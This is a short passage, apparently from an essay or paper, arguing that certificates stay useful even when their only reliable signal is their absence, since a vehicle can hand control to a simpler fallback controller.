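Cullen and colleagues write that the only reliable information users currently get from certification is that a certificate is absent. Even on this most sceptical reading, certificates are useful in a system with a fallback. A missing certificate is little help to someone who wants to know whether a photograph is genuine, but a vehicle can respond to one by handing control to a simpler controller.
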